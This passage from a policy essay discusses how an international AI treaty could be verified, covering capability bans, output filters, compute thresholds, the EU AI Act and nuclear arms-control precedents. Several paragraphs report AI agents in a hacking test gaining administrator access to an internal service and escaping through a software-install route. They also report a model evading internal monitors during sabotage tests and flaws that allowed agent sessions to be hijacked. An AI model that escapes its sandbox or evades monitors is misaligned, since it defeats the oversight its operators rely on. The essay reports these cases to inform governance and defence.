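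Even inspectors who completely understood a model's weights could not fully determine from them whether the model would break this ban. A command to log in to a computer is the same whether or not the owner has agreed to it. Whether the command breaks the rule depends on facts outside the model, such as who owns the computer, what the operator arranged with the owner, and which networks the agent can reach.

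### Safeguards outside the model

An output filter reads what the model produces and blocks forbidden content or commands. Other safeguards restrict which computers an agent can reach, or alert staff when it does something suspicious. None of these safeguards is part of the model's weights, so the owner can turn them off without changing the model's fingerprint. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available with cyber classifiers in July, while the Sol agents in OpenAI's hacking test ran without them. An inspector who compared fingerprints would have found the same model in both cases.

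OpenAI claims that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think the cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but their terms did not cover testing this. OpenAI's published results for Astra also do not establish how well the whole system works, because the company ran its main tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on the model without those safeguards.

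Inspectors could test the model and the filter separately and combine the results. If a model attempts an attack in 29.2% of runs and the filter misses 1% of attempts, about 0.3% of runs end in an attack. But this assumes that the filter's misses are random, and a capable model might find the kinds of attack that the filter misses. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

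The connections between the parts can also fail. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. The testers found two flaws in the released product that together let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. At first they thought the product's other protections made the flaws harmless. They learned otherwise only by attacking the complete system, and could not have learned it by reading the model's weights.

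Some safeguards depend on people. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier run of the same hacking test. Staff traced the activity to the test, and the on-call team advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI made changes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked, so an inspector who checked only the software would have missed the weakness in how staff responded.

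For a ban on systems, inspectors therefore need to send test requests through the same route that real users, including the company's own staff, use. They also need fingerprints of the filter and its settings, and evidence that all traffic passes through it. Staged alarms would show whether employees stop an agent when they should. Most of this would require only query access to the deployed system and records of its configuration, but a machine would have to load the filter's own weights to repeat a sample of its decisions.

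The ban would also have to cover models running with their safeguards off for capability tests, since the Hugging Face attack began in such a test. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents but still let them reach an internal service for installing software, which became their main way out. These tests are safer on computers that have no connection to other networks, such as those in a sealed cluster, and that already have the necessary software installed.

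## Combining limits so that fewer models need examination

Most models are too small to come near a treaty's capability limit, so negotiators could require compliance tests only for models above a compute threshold. Compute is an imperfect guide to ability, so some dangerous models would go untested, but far fewer owners would have to bring their weights to a shared machine.

Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, recommend using training compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that most of the proposals they reviewed apply special rules above a training compute threshold, which ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Some proposals set several thresholds. For example, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would allow only a joint international laboratory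 to train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban all training above 2.5×10^25 FLOP.

### A design with two lines

The following design has lines at 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, which are only examples.

- Below 10^24 FLOP, a party accounts for its chips and does not list its models. It has to show that no job was large enough to cross the line, either by accounting for its chip-hours or by keeping its chips in weakly connected groups, as Scher and Thiergart suggest.
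- Between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, the party declares each model and gives inspectors fingerprints of its weights, code and training data. Nobody outside runs the model.
- Above 10^26 FLOP, a model must pass a confidential capability test in a sealed cluster before anyone uses it. If the score is close to the limit, evaluators may also examine the model's internals.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues also has three levels, but it bans training above its upper threshold, so there would be no new models above it to test.

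Declarations and fingerprints place little burden on the owner and let inspectors test a model later. Suppose researchers find a much better way to use existing models, which makes some models trained with 10^25 FLOP dangerous. The treaty's technical body could then demand tests of models that parties declared a year earlier, if the owners had kept the files and inspectors had confirmed the fingerprints at the time.

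### What happens when a line moves

Suppose a country trains 1,000 models in a year. The numbers in this example are invented. Training takes less than 10^24 FLOP for 900 of them, 10^24 to 10^25 for 60, 10^25 to 10^26 for 20, and more than 10^26 for the last 20.

Ten of the 1,000 models exceed the treaty's capability limit. Five of these are in the largest group, three in the next largest, and one in each of the two smallest. Another ten score so close to the limit that evaluators would want to examine their internals. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that the tests never give a wrong result.

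| Upper line | Models declared | Models tested | Models opened to internal inspection | Models over the limit that nobody tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; inspectors test every model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 100 | 8 | 1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 | 40 | 6 | 2 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 20 | 3 | 5 |

With the line at 10^26, the country brings only 20 models to a sealed cluster, but half of the dangerous models go untested. Lowering the line to 10^25 adds 20 tests and three internal inspections, and catches three more dangerous models. Lowering it again to 10^24 adds 60 tests and two internal inspections, and catches one more. Negotiators might accept those 60 tests if they were worried about biological weapons, but might reasonably stop at 10^25 if the treaty concerned a less destructive ability.

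Inspectors could also test a few randomly chosen models from those declared below the upper line. With the line at 10^26, there are 80 such models, four of them over the limit. If inspectors tested eight, the country would bring 28 models to the cluster instead of 100, and the sample would have a 35% chance of including at least one of the four. Finding one would be a good reason to lower the line.

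The upper line would need to fall in any case as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled each year, the line would drop from 10^26 to about 10^25 FLOP in two years. In the example, that would double the number of tests even if the country trained no more models than before.

Lowering either line also makes undeclared runs harder to find. At 40% utilisation, finishing a secret run within six months would take about 16,000 H100s for 10^26 FLOP, 1,600 for 10^25 and 160 for 10^24. Koopmanschap and Barten describe what satellite images might show at similar sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has an array of cooling towers, which looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

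A lower threshold also increases the number of places to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. They don't rule out a hidden site of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries hard to conceal it. A low threshold therefore brings inspectors into contact with more of an honest party's models and makes it easier for a dishonest party to hide a model.

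### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act already uses a single compute threshold to decide which models deserve scrutiny. The Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which mainly means models with very advanced abilities. Article 51 presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but the developer can try to show that this is wrong.

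Suppose a company plans to train a model with 3×10^25 FLOP.

1. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line or learning that it will.
2. It may argue that this model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument. If it rejects it, the company must test the model, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.
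4. If the company's information is not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It may ask for access through an interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

Crossing the line obliges the company, which knows the model best, to produce evidence, but not to hand over its weights. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want the same burden of proof in international agreements, with developers providing "affirmative evidence of safety". A treaty could treat every model above the upper line as exceeding the capability limit until it passes a sealed test. An owner who considered the test too risky could decline it and leave the model unused, but inspectors would then have to check that it stayed unused.

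The Commission can also apply the extra duties to a model below 10^25 FLOP if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line. A treaty would need a similar power to deal with small, efficient models, but this would be much harder to arrange between rival states. The Commission has legal authority over companies that sell in the EU and can fine them, whereas Washington and Beijing would each have to let the other question models under the agreed line.

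A fixed compute threshold is also likely to cover more models over time, which would add to an authority's workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models had exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165, about seven times as many, with a 5% chance of more than 306. The European Commission can change the threshold, but raising it to 10^26 FLOP would only cut the median forecast by about half, to 81.

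### What arms control treaties left out

Compute thresholds are attractive partly because inspectors can see data centres but not a model's abilities. Negotiators in nuclear arms control seem to have often set limits on things inspectors could see, though not always.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers, meaning silos on land (1,054 American and about 1,618 Soviet) and launch tubes on submarines. Satellites could count silos, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) identifies ten such promises in a database of 33 arms control treaties, all in agreements between two parties.

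The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, a number satellites couldn't see. By 1975, the United States had put missiles with three warheads each in 550 of its silos, so the same 1,054 launchers held 2,154 warheads. Similarly, a developer can train a better model within a compute cap.

SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but never brought into force, also used a presumption to try to close the gap. If a party had ever tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. Unlike the EU's presumption, this one could not be rebutted by showing that a particular missile carried only one warhead.

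In 1963, the same two countries were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but did not limit underground tests. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand tests underground.

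The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20, but permitted the longer-range SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) explains that the two missiles shared a first stage, so inspectors used radiation detectors to tell them apart. The SS-20's three warheads gave a different neutron reading from the SS-25's single warhead.

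The Soviet Union also had to let American inspectors monitor its missile factory at Votkinsk. Thirty of them lived beside it for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. *If you can't trust then verify* adds that inspectors X-rayed any container large enough to hold a banned missile. The treaty did not limit missiles on ships and aircraft, and it let each side remove the nuclear warheads and guidance equipment before destroying the missiles.

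SALT and the test ban fit the claim that negotiators limit the things they can observe. The INF Treaty shows that they can also agree to inspections that let them observe more. If the Soviet Union had also given up the SS-25, inspectors would have had much less need to look inside containers. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a different kind of exception, because it bans an entire class of weapons and has no inspections.

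Under a capability limit, inspectors would face the same problem as at Votkinsk, because a permitted model and a forbidden one can run on the same chips. Help Net Security points out that a model's weights and code give no outward sign of how it will act, so AI has no direct equivalent of a neutron reading. The closest substitute is a sealed test that returns only a pass or fail. Like a neutron reading, it measures one property and hides the rest of the design. But the test has to run the model, whereas a radiation detector works from outside the missile.

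The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research organisation, considers the comparison with arms control a category error. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, that states compete over industrial inputs such as computing power, factories, talent and energy, and that methods of counting and capping weapons were not designed for that kind of competition. The objection applies more to caps than to counting. Inspectors can count chips whatever their use, but a state that accepts a cap on them gives up medical and commercial uses along with military ones. A treaty design that uses compute only to select models for testing avoids much of that loss.

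### Whether better assurance reveals more secrets

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that improving one part of verification can make another part worse. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are running. A rival would also learn from the answers how fast the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

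Summaries would not fully solve this. Daley warns that even a series of brief reports could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially if the other side combined them with satellite images, hiring records and power use. The other side could also keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. In the example above, a rival would learn from the dates of the 100 declarations when each large training run took place and whether the pace was increasing. The treaty could have parties report only once a quarter, but then a warning might come too late. A site with 100,000 chips that started a run of 10^26 FLOP just after one report could finish it in 29 days, two months before the next report.

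In Daley's account, the problem then reinforces itself. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors see, which makes the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents at home use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increases the fear of spying. Daley cites the test ban debate, in which some worried that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but opponents assumed the geology and engineering that would make cheating easiest, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the treaty.

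Lawfare is more hopeful, because confidential computing could let each state prove that it complies without revealing its data. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a particular exchange reveals, but doubts that anyone has shown they can do so across a whole treaty against a determined state. Governments would also still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

Daley's argument is mostly conceptual, and he does not measure how much a rival would learn. The problem seems less serious for a sealed test, which gives a result of a word or two, than for chip accounting, which is continuous and easy to combine with other sources. Reducing contact with weights therefore does not necessarily reduce what inspectors learn. A state may well find it easier to let a machine test one model than to report every month how busy its data centres are.

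Daley proposes three measures to slow the cycle. The inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected and kept. Trusted experts should test possible ways of cheating under agreed assumptions and publish how uncertain the results are. Both sides should begin joint technical trials before their negotiating positions harden.

### Political obstacles

Ankit Panda and James McKeon both have a background in nuclear weapons policy. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), they acknowledge that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but argue that the main obstacles were political, both within countries and between them. They expect the same for AI.

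The history gives them a good deal of support. The inspections at Votkinsk were among the most intrusive ever, and both governments accepted them. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers underground tests, can rely on a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities, yet the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and it has still not entered into force. The 1963 negotiations are less clear evidence. The choice between three inspections and seven was political, but better seismology would have made inspections unnecessary.

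Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections happen automatically. Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. The INF Treaty scored 54 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. They decided themselves how much each feature counts, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 35 points probably does not depend on those exact choices.

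Jeremie Harris, who advises on AI policy at the consultancy Gladstone AI, sees both kinds of obstacle. In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he calls a US–China treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and says the technology to confirm a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today.

If Panda and McKeon are right, keeping inspectors away from most weights will not by itself make a treaty acceptable, because opponents may have other objections. Panda and McKeon also advise against designing verification around worst cases. In the example with 1,000 models, a requirement to miss none would mean testing all of them, which few governments would accept.

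### Starting with partial limits

Both objections favour starting with a smaller agreement, which could include chip accounting, declarations and fingerprints and leave capability tests for later. Daley thinks an agreement that only gives warning of large training runs would be weaker than a cap but still useful, because both sides could continue development with less fear of surprise. He concedes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage would have little reason to join. Wan and colleagues think reporting duties and agreed triggers are more feasible for AI than deep access to models and training data. Scher and colleagues, who want a near-total halt, also propose introducing their treaty in stages.

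An automatic trigger would also make tests routine, so that asking for one implied no suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states rarely demand inspections of a suspected violator that has a powerful ally, and they recommend that unusual computing activity lead to an inspection without anyone having to make an accusation. Crossing a compute line could trigger a test in the same way.

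A limited agreement may also avoid some of the political difficulty. The 1972 SALT agreement on launchers was a five-year interim agreement, and Congress approved it by joint resolution, which doesn't need the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty does. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance, and did not ratify the treaty until 1990, after scientists from both countries had measured explosions together at each other's test sites in 1988. Similar joint trials of chip accounting and sealed tests could begin before any AI treaty exists.

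Partial arms limits have often failed to restrain what they left out. Countries kept testing nuclear weapons underground after the 1963 partial test ban, and the United States and the Soviet Union added warheads to launchers whose numbers SALT had frozen. An AI treaty that restricted only large training runs would likewise leave other ways of making models more capable unrestricted. Slow progress on a treaty would also do more harm with AI than it did with nuclear testing. Experts spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI's abilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months.

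A first agreement should therefore set an early date for reviewing both lines, perhaps after six months. It should also require fingerprints from the start, even if nobody has agreed on a capability test, so that inspectors can examine earlier models once there is a test.
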